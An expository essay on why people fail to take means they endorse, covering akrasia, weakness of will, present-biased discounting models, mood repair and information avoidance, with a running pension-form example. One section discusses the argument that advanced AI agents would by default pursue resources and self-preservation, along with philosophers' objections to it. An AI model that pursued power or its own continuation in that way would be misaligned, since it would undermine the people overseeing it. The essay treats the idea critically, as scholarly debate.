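# Why people neglect means they endorse, and whether artificial agents would too

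## What it means to neglect a means you endorse

People often fail to do things they agree would serve their goals. They put off saving, seeing a doctor, learning a skill or finding out how a project is going, and many of them believe throughout that these things are worth doing. Philosophers have argued about such failures since Plato, and more recently economists and psychologists have tried to measure and explain them. The subject now also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, where much depends on whether an artificial agent would reliably do what serves its goals.

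Suppose Ruth wants a comfortable retirement. She could raise her contribution to her employer's savings plan by filling in a form that takes about an hour. In January she agrees that the form is worth an hour, and in June she still agrees, but by December she has not filled it in.

Ruth is fictional, but many real people behave as she does. In *Defined Contribution Pensions*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002) surveyed employees of a large US food company and matched the answers of 195 of them to the records of the company's retirement plan. Of the respondents, 68 percent said they were saving too little. On average, these people were putting 5.8 percent of their income into the plan, compared with 9.0 percent for those who thought their rate was about right. Roughly a third of those who said they saved too little planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, but only 14 percent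 of those planners had done so four months later.

The last step is based on few people, since the percentages imply about 46 planners, of whom six or seven followed through. Choi and colleagues also concede that the answers are hard to interpret, because it is unclear what respondents mean by saving "too little" or by intending to save more. To know whether these employees are like Ruth, we need a fairly exact account of what is wrong with her.

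### Neglect and its neighbours

An instrumental action is one that someone takes because it helps bring about something else she wants. People fill in pension forms, for example, to get a pension. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way calls people instrumentally rational when they take necessary and effective means to their ends, and gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking and therefore stops buying cigarettes.

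A neglected means is an instrumental action that a person judges worth taking, could take, and does not take. So Ruth neglects the form only if she wants the retirement income, believes that the form would help her get it and is worth filling in, is able to fill it in, and doesn't. The belief that it is worth filling in matters because, as Way points out, the means to one of your ends may be wicked or crazy, and then you ought not to take it. For example, someone who would like more money but declines to embezzle it has not neglected a means.

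If one of the conditions fails, Ruth has a different problem. She may never have heard of the plan, for example, or may wrongly believe that her employer already pays in enough. Her problem would then be ignorance, which a leaflet might correct. Ignorance is not the obvious explanation for the employees in the survey, because they all had internet access at work, and Choi and colleagues found that people with more internet experience also reported knowing more about money.

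Or perhaps she can't do it. The philosopher R. M. Hare's example is Medea, helpless before her own passions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) recounts. Few failures are like Medea's. The philosopher J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice cream that had been divided into one portion per diner, and wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Pension records provide similar evidence. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an employer that at one time required new staff to choose a contribution rate by a deadline and later let them sign up whenever they liked. Three months into the job, participation was 28 percentage points higher under the deadline, so evidently many of the people who delay are able to sign up.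 The comparison is less informative about ignorance, because people who must return a form also learn that the plan exists.

A third possibility is that Ruth changes her mind. If she decides in March that she would rather pay off her mortgage, and drops the form for that reason, she is acting on her current view of what is best. She is not being inconsistent, even if she would have disapproved in January.

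Ruth has gone a year without filling in the form, but she didn't fail at any particular moment, because on any given evening she could truthfully say that tomorrow would do. *'Early Stage' Instrumental Irrationality* (Kalis and Kaiser, 2018) argues that we should assess the agent rather than a single moment. She is irrational if she has a goal, has enough ability and opportunity to reach it, and still fails to. The paper also describes people whose trouble starts earlier, such as someone who is miserable at work and never gets clear that she wants to leave, or who knows she wants to leave and can't think of a step that seems any good. Such people reach no conclusion about what to do, so they have no endorsed means to neglect. In practice the line is blurry, and a person who has thought on and off for months that she should talk to her boss is somewhere near it.

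### Acting against one's better judgment

The traditional philosophical name for what Ruth does is akrasia: acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best, all things considered. Plato's Socrates denied that anyone ever does this, but most people believe they have done it themselves. The definition that modern philosophers usually start from is Donald Davidson's, published in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that a person who does *b* acts "incontinently", his word for akratically, if and only if

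- she does *b* intentionally,
- she believes that some other action *a* is open to her, and
- she judges *a* better than *b*, all things considered.

Let *b* be an evening of television and *a* an evening with the form.

The phrase "all things considered" matters because Davidson also accepted two principles that seem to make akrasia impossible. The first is that if a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will do *a* if she does either intentionally. The second is that if she judges *a* better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more. Together they imply that nobody intentionally watches television while judging the form better.

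Davidson avoided the contradiction by distinguishing two judgments. The first is that *a* is better in light of all the reasons one has considered, which is a judgment relative to those reasons. The second is the unconditional judgment that *a* is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the first to Hercule Poirot granting that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard, without yet concluding that Mustard did it. The akratic person makes the first judgment but not the second, so the two principles don't apply to her and she doesn't contradict herself. She does break a rule of rationality, that one should do what one judges best on all the relevant reasons available.

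Many later philosophers thought Davidson's account covered too few cases. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is in low spirits, has drunk much of a bottle of wine, and has an early start the next day. Sam tells a friend outright that it would be best to abstain, but he keeps drinking. He seems to have finished his reasoning. If Sam is possible, people can act against even their unconditional judgments, and Davidson's account explains only some cases.

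Davidson's distinction still helps interpret the pension survey. Choi and colleagues asked employees how much they should *ideally* be saving and how their actual rate compared. A person can think that 14 percent would be ideal but that, with the rent due, 5 percent is the best she can sensibly do this year. She then falls short of her ideal without acting against her judgment of what is best overall. Some of the 68 may well be in that position, and they are neither akratic nor neglecting anything.

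Akrasia is also different from a lack of skill at pursuing ends. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, remarks that many people have an extraordinary talent for procrastinating over tasks they regard as worthy but difficult. Ruth may plan and carry out a reorganisation of her entire kitchen to stay away from her desk. She is using her practical intelligence effectively, but for an end that she herself ranks lower.

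### Giving up a resolution

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) argues that weakness of will and akrasia are different failings, though philosophers long treated them as the same. Holton imagines a man who accepts that all the arguments favour giving up meat but eats it anyway, cheerfully admitting that he has never intended to stop. He is akratic, but hardly anyone would call him weak-willed. That term fits someone who has repeatedly vowed to stop eating meat but keeps giving in.

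For Holton, weakness of will is an over-readiness to abandon one's resolutions. A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat the contrary inclinations she expects to feel when the time comes. She shows weakness of will when she unreasonably revises the resolution under pressure from those inclinations. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and finds after one day that the thirst is far worse than expected, does well to give up, so she is not weak-willed.

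With the pension form, Ruth could show either failing without the other. Suppose that every evening she judges that doing the form now would be best, but she watches television instead and has never resolved to do it. She is akratic without being weak-willed. Now suppose that on Monday she resolves to do the form on Saturday morning, precisely because she knows she will feel lazy then. On Saturday she feels lazy and talks herself into believing that her contribution was fine all along. This is weakness of will but not akrasia, because she no longer judges that doing the form would be best. She would show both failings if she dropped the resolution while admitting that she ought to keep it. Alison McIntyre, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that someone who does this typically does better than someone who rationalises, since she at least stays clear-headed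 about her reasons.

The survey respondents divide in roughly the same way. Of the 68 in every 100 who said they saved too little, 44 had no plan to save more, and if any of them were failing by their own standards, the failure was akrasia. Another 21 had a plan and didn't carry it out. They may have shown weakness of will, but we can't be sure, because a plan reported in a web survey may be much less than a resolution.

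People can also be strong-willed in acting against their best judgment, as Yao points out in *Strong-willed Akrasia*. Ruth would be an example if she had sworn years ago never to let an employer handle her savings, and kept her vow by refusing to sign even after she came to think the plan was best for her.

Holton later softened his claim about ordinary language. Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments on how people use the phrase and concluded that the everyday notion is more like a cluster, and that whether it applies depends on several factors. But the two failings remain distinct whatever people call them. Neglect is broader than either. Ruth could leave the form in the drawer until December without ever defying her judgment at the time or breaking a resolution, if she decided each evening that tomorrow really was the better day.

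### Useful to almost everyone, pursued by fewer

A pension contribution is money for later, and money is one of the few means that serve almost any goal. Others are health, knowledge, allies and keeping one's options open. A person who wants to write novels and a person who wants to win elections both do better if they are healthy and solvent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this observation central to the debate about advanced AI. He argued that resources, self-preservation and a few similar things would help an agent with almost any final goal, "implying" that a broad range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to this inference by separating two claims. The convergent instrumental value thesis is that such things would probably be valuable for the agent to *have*. The instrumental convergence thesis is that it would probably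 be rational for the agent to *pursue* them. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail. Whether a thing is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up, what it would risk, and what else it could be doing.

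Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws nearly the same distinction and adds that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

Gallow and Thorstad both describe agents with good reasons not to pursue something useful. Ruth has no such reason. She has no scruples about the form and thinks it is worth the hour it would take, but she doesn't pursue it. Her case differs from that of the billionaire and the bank, where the means is useful but not worth pursuing. Human neglect is the failure to pursue a means that one thinks is worth the trouble. Gallow leaves this possibility aside by asking what an ideally rational agent would choose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,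 is more sympathetic to the idea that agents converge on power, but he too makes predictions only for instrumentally rational agents. Anyone predicting what people will do about their pensions can't assume they are instrumentally rational, and whether it is safe to assume this of artificial agents is in dispute.

Much of that dispute is about coherence, which means having preferences and beliefs that fit together, so that the agent does not defeat its own ends. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of an incoherent person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs.

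There are four main explanations of why people like Ruth leave the form in the drawer. The first is that they give the present too much weight, so a dull hour tonight counts for more than years of income later. The second is that they avoid what feels bad, and a pension form reminds Ruth of old age and of how little she has saved. The third is that the mind is divided, and the part of Ruth that agrees about the form is not the part that decides how she spends the evening. The fourth is that there is no weakness to explain, because Ruth is doing what makes sense for her given all the drawbacks and uncertainties she faces, whatever she tells a survey.

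Writers disagree about whether artificial agents would also neglect means they endorse. Some expect such failings to disappear as agents become more capable, because of coherence pressure, which is any incentive or selection process that makes an agent more coherent over time. Others expect similar failings to persist, because an artificial agent could also change its preferences as a deadline approaches, or contain parts with different goals.

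## The view that people give the present too much weight

On the first explanation, Ruth never gets to the form because the dull hour is always today and the pension is always years away. Economists make this precise with a discount function, which is the weight an agent now gives to a benefit or cost, as a function of how far off it is. If *t* is the delay in days, the three best-known discount functions are:

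- exponential: δ^t
- hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kt)
- quasi-hyperbolic: 1 for the present, and βδ^t for any later day

Under exponential discounting, each day of delay shrinks a benefit's value by the same factor δ. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first few days shrink it a lot and later days much less. A larger *k* makes the drop steeper. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is exponential discounting plus present bias, an extra discount β on everything that is not immediate. If β = 1, there is no present bias.

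The three come apart when a choice gets closer. Suppose someone can have 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 days, and can choose again once the 30 days are up. This is what the options are worth to her at each time:

| Discounting | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 31 days | 100 today | 110 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 100 | 104.5 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 100 | 91.7 |
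| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75, δ = 1 | 75 | 82.5 | 100 | 82.5 |

The exponential discounter prefers the 110 on both occasions, while the other two plan to wait for it and then take the 100. With these numbers, the hyperbolic discounter changes her mind when the first payment is about five days off, and the quasi-hyperbolic one only on the day itself. Both are time-inconsistent, because their preferences reverse even though they have learned nothing new. Of the discount functions that depend only on the delay, only the exponential never produces such a reversal.

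The economist Robert Strotz analysed preferences of this kind in 1956. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who studied self-control in pigeons as well as people, was among those who later used the hyperbolic curve to describe the pull of immediate rewards. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the quasi-hyperbolic formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. In the 1990s David Laibson, a co-author of the pension survey, applied it to a single person's self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an everyday example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), using work instead of money. They suggest that in February virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but that when April 1 comes, most of us are apt to put it off.

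### Putting off a form

To explain why Ruth's form is still in the drawer in December, we need a model in which a person can choose again every day, not just a reversal between two dates. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models someone who each day either does a task or does nothing. The task takes effort on the day she does it and brings benefits from the next day on.

Suppose the form takes Ruth 10 units of effort and then yields 2 units of benefit a day until a fixed end date a year away. Let β = 0.75 and δ = 1, so she gives everything after today three-quarters of its full weight. If she does the form today rather than tomorrow, the effort counts as 10 instead of 7.5, which is 2.5 more. In return she gets one more day of benefits, worth 2, which she values today at 1.5. So she would rather do it tomorrow.

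What she does next depends on whether she foresees that she will change her mind. Suppose she is naive, meaning that she doesn't. She expects to fill in the form tomorrow, which looks like the best day from today's standpoint. But tomorrow she faces the same comparison and delays again. She loses 2 units with each day's delay, so after 30 days she has lost 60, six times what she would have lost by filling in the form.

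She is neglecting the form without being akratic, since each evening she judges that tomorrow is the better day.

A sophisticated Ruth, who foresees her changes of mind, does much better with the same β. If she waited two days, she would lose two days of benefits, worth 3 as felt today, to save 2.5 in effort. She therefore accepts a delay of one day but not two, and will wait today only if she is confident of acting tomorrow. She can work out whether she would act tomorrow by reasoning backward from the end date. With seven days of benefits left, the form would still be just worth doing (14 × 0.75 = 10.5, against 10 in effort), but with six left it would not, so she would do it with seven left. With eight left, she would therefore wait a day. With nine left, waiting would mean a two-day delay, so she would act at once. The same pattern repeats back to the present, so she does the form either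 today or tomorrow.

If β = 1, putting the form off saves nothing and costs 2, so she does it immediately.

With δ = 1, a cost *c* and a daily benefit *v*, a naive person delays when (1 − β)c is greater than βv. For Ruth's form, this means any β below about 0.83. But if the form yielded only half a unit a day, a β of 0.95 would be low enough to make her delay. She would then lose about 180 units over the year by putting off a 10-unit chore, though her bias would be hardly noticeable in any single choice. *Doing It Now or Later* shows more generally that when the cost is immediate, even a very small present bias can do severe harm to naive people, while sophisticated people lose little from it.

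Few people are completely naive about themselves, so O'Donoghue and Rabin added people who know they are biased but underestimate how much. Suppose Ruth's β is 0.75 and she thinks it will be 0.85 from tomorrow on. A person with a β of 0.85 would complete the form at once, so Ruth expects to do it tomorrow and delays forever, as a naive person would. If she thought her future β would be 0.80, she would expect to delay tomorrow too, and this would get her to act. Depending on the task, a small error about one's own bias can be enough to cause endless delay.

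The same paper explains why adding a better option can lead someone to do nothing. Suppose Ruth is naive and has a milder bias, β = 0.9. She fills in the simple form on the first day, because doing it then rather than the next day adds 1 to the effort as she weighs it and 1.8 to the benefit. Now suppose her employer also lets her pick her own investment funds, which takes 60 units of effort to do properly and yields 5 a day. This is much better over a year, so she plans to do it. But doing it today rather than tomorrow adds 6 to the effort and only 4.5 to the benefit, so she puts it off, and she doesn't fill in the simple form either. She picks the task by its long-run value, but whether she starts today depends on the effort today and the value of a single day's benefit. People may therefore procrastinate more on important goals than on unimportant ones, because important goals invite more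 ambitious plans.

Foresight can help or hurt. In an example from *Doing It Now or Later*, a student with β = 0.5 can see a film on each of four Saturdays, and the films improve each week, with values to her of 3, 5, 8 and 13. If she has to give up one film to write a report, foresight helps. A naive student postpones the report every week and misses the best film, while a sophisticated one expects to keep postponing and so writes it on the second Saturday. Suppose instead that she has a coupon for a single film. The naive student waits until the third week, because she expects to hold out for the fourth. The sophisticated student knows she would give in during week three, so she sees no point in waiting in week two, and therefore none in week one, and she uses the coupon on the first and worst film.

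Some experimental evidence also counts against the prediction about foresight. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) sorted participants into types and had them do a tedious job on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the reverse of what the model implies. Perhaps the sorting was imperfect, since it is hard to measure what people believe about their own future choices. But the theory's claims about self-knowledge have less support than its claims about β.

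### Projects with several steps

The form takes one sitting, but learning a skill or finishing a degree takes many. The computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a project as a graph. Each node is a state of partial progress, each arrow is an action with a cost, and the agent has to get from a start node to a goal node. At every node she picks the path to the goal with the lowest total cost, counting the next step at full cost and each later step at β times its cost. She takes one step along that path, then chooses again from the new node. She is naive, so she doesn't expect to change her mind, and δ = 1.

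Their first example has three routes and β = 0.5. The second and third routes begin with the same step.

| Route | Step costs | True total | As it looks at the start | As it looks after the shared step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | no longer available |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

She sets out on route B because it seems to take the least effort. After one step, route C seems easier, because its next step is easy and its hard step comes later. She switches to C, which she would never have chosen at the start, and ends up spending 26 units of effort when she could have spent 20.

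With other graphs the waste can be far greater. Kleinberg and Oren build on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who had a parcel to post and for months kept deciding to post it the next day. Suppose that waiting takes no effort but that the effort needed to finish the job grows by 30 percent a day. With β = 0.75, the agent compares an effort of 1 today with 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 tomorrow. Waiting seems to save 2.5 percent, so the agent waits, and it makes the same choice every day. After 10 days the job takes about 14 times the original effort, and after 30 days about 2,600 times.

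The ratio of the effort the agent spends to the least she could have spent can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Kleinberg and Oren also proved that any graph in which the ratio grows this fast must contain a large copy of Akerlof's structure, a long chain of states, each with a way to the goal. So waste on this scale requires repeated opportunities to put off finishing.

If the agent is free to quit, she may also start projects and abandon them. Suppose a project's first step takes 1 unit of effort, its second takes 4, and the reward at the end is worth 7, again with β = 0.5. At the start, the effort looks like 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward like 3.5, so she begins. After the first step, she faces 4 units of effort for a reward that still looks like 3.5, so she gives up. Buying a gym membership and not using it may be an example.

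Removing options can help such an agent. In another of the paper's examples, a student with β = 0.5 has three weeks to complete two small projects for a reward of 16. A week without a project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one project takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. She leaves both for the last week. By then the reward seems worth only 8 to her, less than the effort of 9, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, she finishes. A student with β = 1 could never gain from losing an option like this.

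### How strong is the bias?

Present bias could therefore produce the behaviour, but whether people have enough of it is an empirical question. For a long time, most of the evidence came from experiments in which people chose between sums of money paid on different dates. These experiments are hard to interpret because someone who takes 100 dollars today doesn't have to spend it today, and she may take it only because she isn't sure the experimenter will pay her next month.

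Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, used work instead. They recruited Berkeley students for seven weeks, and their main analysis covers 80 of them. The jobs were transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, and each task took just under a minute. In week 1, the students divided tasks between week 2 and week 3 at several exchange rates, so that one extra task in week 2 might save them half a task in week 3, or one and a half. In week 2, with the work now due, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw then decided which of their choices they had to carry out. Everyone who finished got 100 dollars in week 7, so when they were paid couldn't affect when they chose to work. The students did at least 20 tasks before making any choice, so they knew how boring the work was.

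When choosing a week ahead, students assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date. On the day itself they assigned 24.1, about 9 percent fewer. This implies a β of about 0.89 for effort. For money, the same students had a β between 0.97 and 0.99, which is very little present bias.

The shift is real but modest, since 2.5 tasks is about two minutes of work. The researchers classified 56 percent of the students as present-biased about effort and 29 percent as the opposite, meaning they took on more work on the day than they had planned. Some of this is presumably noise.

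The best reason to think that the average isn't just noise comes from week 4, when Augenblick and colleagues offered students a commitment device, an arrangement by which an agent restricts or penalises its own later choices. This one would make the students' advance choices much more likely to count than their choices on the day. When it was free, 59 percent accepted. Those who accepted had earlier cut their same-day work by 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 among those who declined. If the first group had cut back for reasons they endorsed, it is unclear why they would want to stop themselves from doing so again. But the demand for commitment was weak, since virtually nobody would pay more than 25 cents for it.

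The pooled evidence also suggests that present bias is weak for money and stronger for other things. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimated β at 0.94 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). The estimate for effort was between the two.

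Earlier estimates showed stronger present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, pooled 62 papers and got 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Correcting for selective reporting raised the figure for money to 0.87, because strongly biased results were more likely to be published. The estimates for money had also moved toward 1 over the years. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, looked only at studies in which people divide an amount between dates, as the Berkeley students did. They also found present bias on average, and that it was modestly over-reported. In their data the gap between money and other rewards weakened after correction, so it may be smaller than the estimates of 0.94 and 0.75 suggest.

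A naive Ruth delays the form if her β is below 0.83. At 0.75 she never does it, and at 0.89, the Berkeley figure for effort, she does it on the first day. But real forms vary in how much people lose by waiting a day, and one more day of pension contributions is worth little compared with a tedious hour. So a β of 0.89 is low enough to explain a good deal of procrastination if people are naive, but almost none if they are sophisticated.

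The figure of 0.89 may understate the bias in ordinary life. The 2021 meta-analysis by Cheung and colleagues found stronger bias in the general adult population than among university students. Also, in most experiments, including the one at Berkeley, each choice has only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of the choice was certain. Ruth's choice has a certain consequence too, since deciding to watch television instead will get her out of the form tonight.

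### Do steep discounters procrastinate more?

If discounting causes procrastination, people who discount more steeply should put things off for longer. Surprisingly few studies have checked.

Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, gave 43 adults in Paris ten real administrative forms, such as a passport renewal, and told them they would be paid for taking part in the study only if they returned all ten within 30 days. Each person had already made many hypothetical choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and between a smaller effort soon and a larger one later. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's discount rates for reward (*k_R*) and effort (*k_E*). Hyperbolic curves fitted the choices better than the β-δ formula. However, similar curves also appear in choices that involve no delay, so a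 good fit may not show that the curves measure patience.

The people who discounted effort more steeply took longer to return the forms. Their discount rate for reward made no significant difference. Le Bouc and Pessiglione account for this by giving the value of doing a task after *d* days as

R/(1 + k_R·d) − E/(1 + k_E·d),

where *R* is the reward and *E* the effort. Suppose a task has a reward of 12 and an effort cost of 10, and that k_R is 0.01 and k_E is 0.1. Doing it now is worth 2. Doing it tomorrow is worth about 2.8, because the effort has shrunk in prospect and the reward hardly has. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, by contrast, effort and reward have the same β, and the temptation to wait comes from the fact that the reward arrives later than the effort. That can't be the whole story for chores that pay off at once. With a single discount rate, anyone who thought such a chore worthwhile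 would do it immediately.

The experiment also supports the idea that people decide afresh each day. A model in which participants reconsidered the forms daily fitted the return dates better than one in which they picked a date at the start and kept to it.

In other experiments, too, effort seemed smaller when it was further in the future, though not under all conditions. Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, asked people to imagine doing mental work for 20 dollars, and the reward lost more of its appeal the sooner they would have to do the work. In *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* (2026), where all payments came a month after the experiment, postponing work made it more attractive only if it was demanding. In a pilot with eight people, Le Bouc and Pessiglione found no preference for later effort when each option named the exact day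 for the work; if anything, participants preferred to do it sooner. The preference for delay appeared only after the researchers replaced the dates with deadlines, which most forms also have.

Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, measured delay differently. Psychology students at New York University had to spend seven hours as research participants during a 109-day semester, and got nothing extra for finishing early. Zhang and Ma used the university's records of when each student did each half-hour to calculate the average day on which the student did the work. Among 84 students, it ranged from day 19 to day 101. After the semester, the students chose between sums of money now and later, and the researchers paid out some of these choices. Students who discounted money more steeply tended to work later, with a correlation of 0.28.

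A correlation of 0.28 means that discounting accounts for about 8 percent of the variation between students. When procrastination was measured by the day on which students finished, or by their answers to a questionnaire, the correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Zhang and Ma suggest that the average day is a more precise measure, which is plausible, but the difference between 0.28 and 0.21 could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Most earlier studies, including the one in Paris, had failed to find a link between procrastination and the discounting of rewards.

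Even if the correlations hold up, they don't show that the students were neglecting something they endorsed. The students got the same course credit at the end of the semester no matter when they did their hours, so anyone who discounts the future at all, even exponentially, had a reason to do the work as late as she safely could. She could plan this on the first day and never regret it. The study therefore connects procrastination with impatience, but not with time inconsistency. To show neglect, one would need to know when the students had meant to do the hours. The Berkeley experiment did record plans, but it didn't track how its students behaved in the rest of their lives.

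The Paris study's analysis of delays leaves out six of the 43 participants because they never returned their forms and so had no return date. These six most resemble Ruth. Le Bouc and Pessiglione warn that their sample may be too small, and that their results don't explain why effort loses more weight than reward with distance in time. Forgetting may also play a part, since someone who thinks of the forms once a week has fewer chances to do them than someone who thinks of them daily.

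We also can't conclude from a correlation that discounting is the cause. Zhang and Ma mention that people differ in how long the same stretch of time feels. Someone to whom a month seems very long may think she has plenty of time for her research hours, and may also be reluctant to wait a month for money. She would then score high on both measures without either affecting the other.

A more informative study would change how much people value future outcomes and measure whether they procrastinate less. A randomised, double-blind trial from 2026, *Modulating task-outcome value to mitigate real-world procrastination via noninvasive brain stimulation*, comes close. Adults with chronic procrastination received seven sessions of either real or sham electrical stimulation over the left prefrontal cortex. Those who received real stimulation procrastinated less in daily life, and the effect was still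 there six months later. The people who improved most had come to value the outcomes of their tasks more highly, and a reduced dislike of the tasks did not account for the improvement. This fits the idea that procrastinators give too little weight to later benefits better than it fits the Paris result about effort. But the trial randomised only who received the stimulation, not whose valuations rose, so something else that the stimulation changed might have both raised the valuations and reduced the procrastination.

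## The view that people avoid tasks and facts that feel bad

Another explanation is that Ruth avoids the form because it makes her feel bad, and she feels better when she puts it back in the drawer. Sirois and Pychyl (2013), in *Procrastination and the Priority of Short-Term Mood Regulation*, argue that much procrastination is mood repair of this kind, in which people make themselves feel better now and leave the task to their future selves.

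The process can feed on itself:

1. Ruth thinks of the form and feels dread, or doubts that she will understand it.
2. She turns to something else and feels relieved.
3. The relief rewards her for turning away, so she does it more readily the next time.
4. The form is still there, and now she also feels guilty about the delay. The next time she thinks of it she feels worse than before, and turning away brings more relief.

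The best evidence that bad moods cause delay is a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Tice, Bratslavsky and Baumeister, which Sirois and Pychyl describe. Participants put in a bad mood spent more time procrastinating when they could have been preparing for the next task. Since the experimenters induced the mood, it can't have been a result of the procrastination. But for the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that people put off a particular task because they dread it.

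The evidence about guilt is mostly correlational. Procrastinators report more shame and guilt than other people, and feel more anxious when they recall past delays. Regret might also prolong a delay. The psychologists Tykocinski and Pittman found that people who have missed one opportunity tend to pass up similar ones later, because acting would remind them of what they lost. If Ruth signed in June, she would have to think about five months of missed contributions, so she may prefer not to sign at all. Sirois also found that procrastinators who looked back on a stressful episode tended to think of ways it could have gone worse. This is comforting, but it teaches them less than thinking "if only I had started sooner".

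If guilt contributes to delay, people should delay less when they feel less guilty, and Sirois and Pychyl cite a 2010 study by Wohl, Pychyl and Bennett as evidence that they do. Some of their other evidence fits the theory less well. In a six-month study of adults trying to adopt healthier habits, habitual procrastinators were less likely to succeed. They were also more easily tempted by pleasant social occasions, but not by temptations that come with a bad mood. So attraction to something more enjoyable may matter as much as the wish to escape something unpleasant. The brain-stimulation trial also counts against the theory, since a reduced dislike of tasks did not explain why participants improved.

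Meta-analyses of procrastination by Van Eerde (2003) and Steel (2007) don't favour either explanation. As Sirois and Pychyl summarise them, procrastination is associated with low conscientiousness, tasks people find unpleasant, and late rewards. The mood-repair theory would predict the link with unpleasantness, and a discounting theory would predict the link with late rewards. Sirois and Pychyl acknowledge that such correlations don't reveal the process behind them.

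### Dread that spreads

Dread of the form may also spread to things that remind Ruth of it. Suppose her employer emails her a reminder. She avoids opening the email, and then avoids her inbox because the email is in it. Other messages pile up, some of them urgent, and soon she would dread the inbox even if the reminder were gone.

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, call this an "ugh field". *Aversion*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists an April 2010 post with that title by a user called Roko. The idea is that the mind learns to attach pain to the earliest reliable sign that pain is coming. At first Ruth feels bad only when she works on the form. Later she feels bad when she plans to work on it, and eventually as soon as she thinks of it, so she flinches from the thought before she has considered the form.

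If this is right, Ruth never gets as far as comparing a dull hour tonight with years of income later. She would still say the form was worth an hour if asked.

The evidence for ugh fields is introspective. Many readers recognised the description and gave their own examples, such as unpaid bills and unanswered voicemail. Their replies are good evidence that the experience is common, but weaker evidence about its cause, because people who have avoided thinking about something for months are unlikely to know how the avoidance began.

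### Not looking

Some people decline free and useful information because it may be unpleasant, a behavior called information avoidance. It is easier to study than dread because computers record when people log in to their accounts.

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, found that people looked at their investments online more often when the stock market had risen. Someone who hears that the market has fallen can guess that her savings have fallen too, but won't know by how much until she logs in. In Sweden, where citizens choose how to invest part of their state pension, about 10,900 people a day logged in between 2002 and 2004. When the stock index was 1 percent higher relative to its average over the previous four days, 120 to 140 more people looked at their accounts without trading, just over 1 percent of the daily average. At Vanguard, a large US investment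 company, the same rise went with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins a day, or 5 to 6 percent.

A desire to trade does not seem to explain why people log in more in rising markets. In the Swedish data, the number of people who only looked still moved with the index after Karlsson and colleagues controlled for trading (a correlation of 0.35), while trading hardly moved with the index once they controlled for looking (0.04).

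In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) followed 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008, choosing people who received no paper statements. Logins were 9.5 percent lower on the day after the Dow Jones index fell. The gap shrank somewhat but remained when the researchers controlled for the number of front-page stories about the market and other factors. The median investor logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on one, so most people who looked were not there to trade.

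People who held only bonds did the opposite and logged in more when the stock market was down. A fall in share prices was not bad news for them, and may have been a pleasant reminder of a good decision. Their difference from shareholders is hard to explain if people were simply responding to the news. But a large enough fall apparently made people want to know the news rather than avoid it. After a one-day fall of more than about 3 percent, they logged in more than after a day with no change.

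Investors also avoid bad news they already know. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) found that clients of a British stockbroker logged in more when a share they had recently bought was up. Among clients who logged in on a Saturday, those whose new share had gained on Friday were also more likely to log in again on Sunday, when there was nothing new to see.

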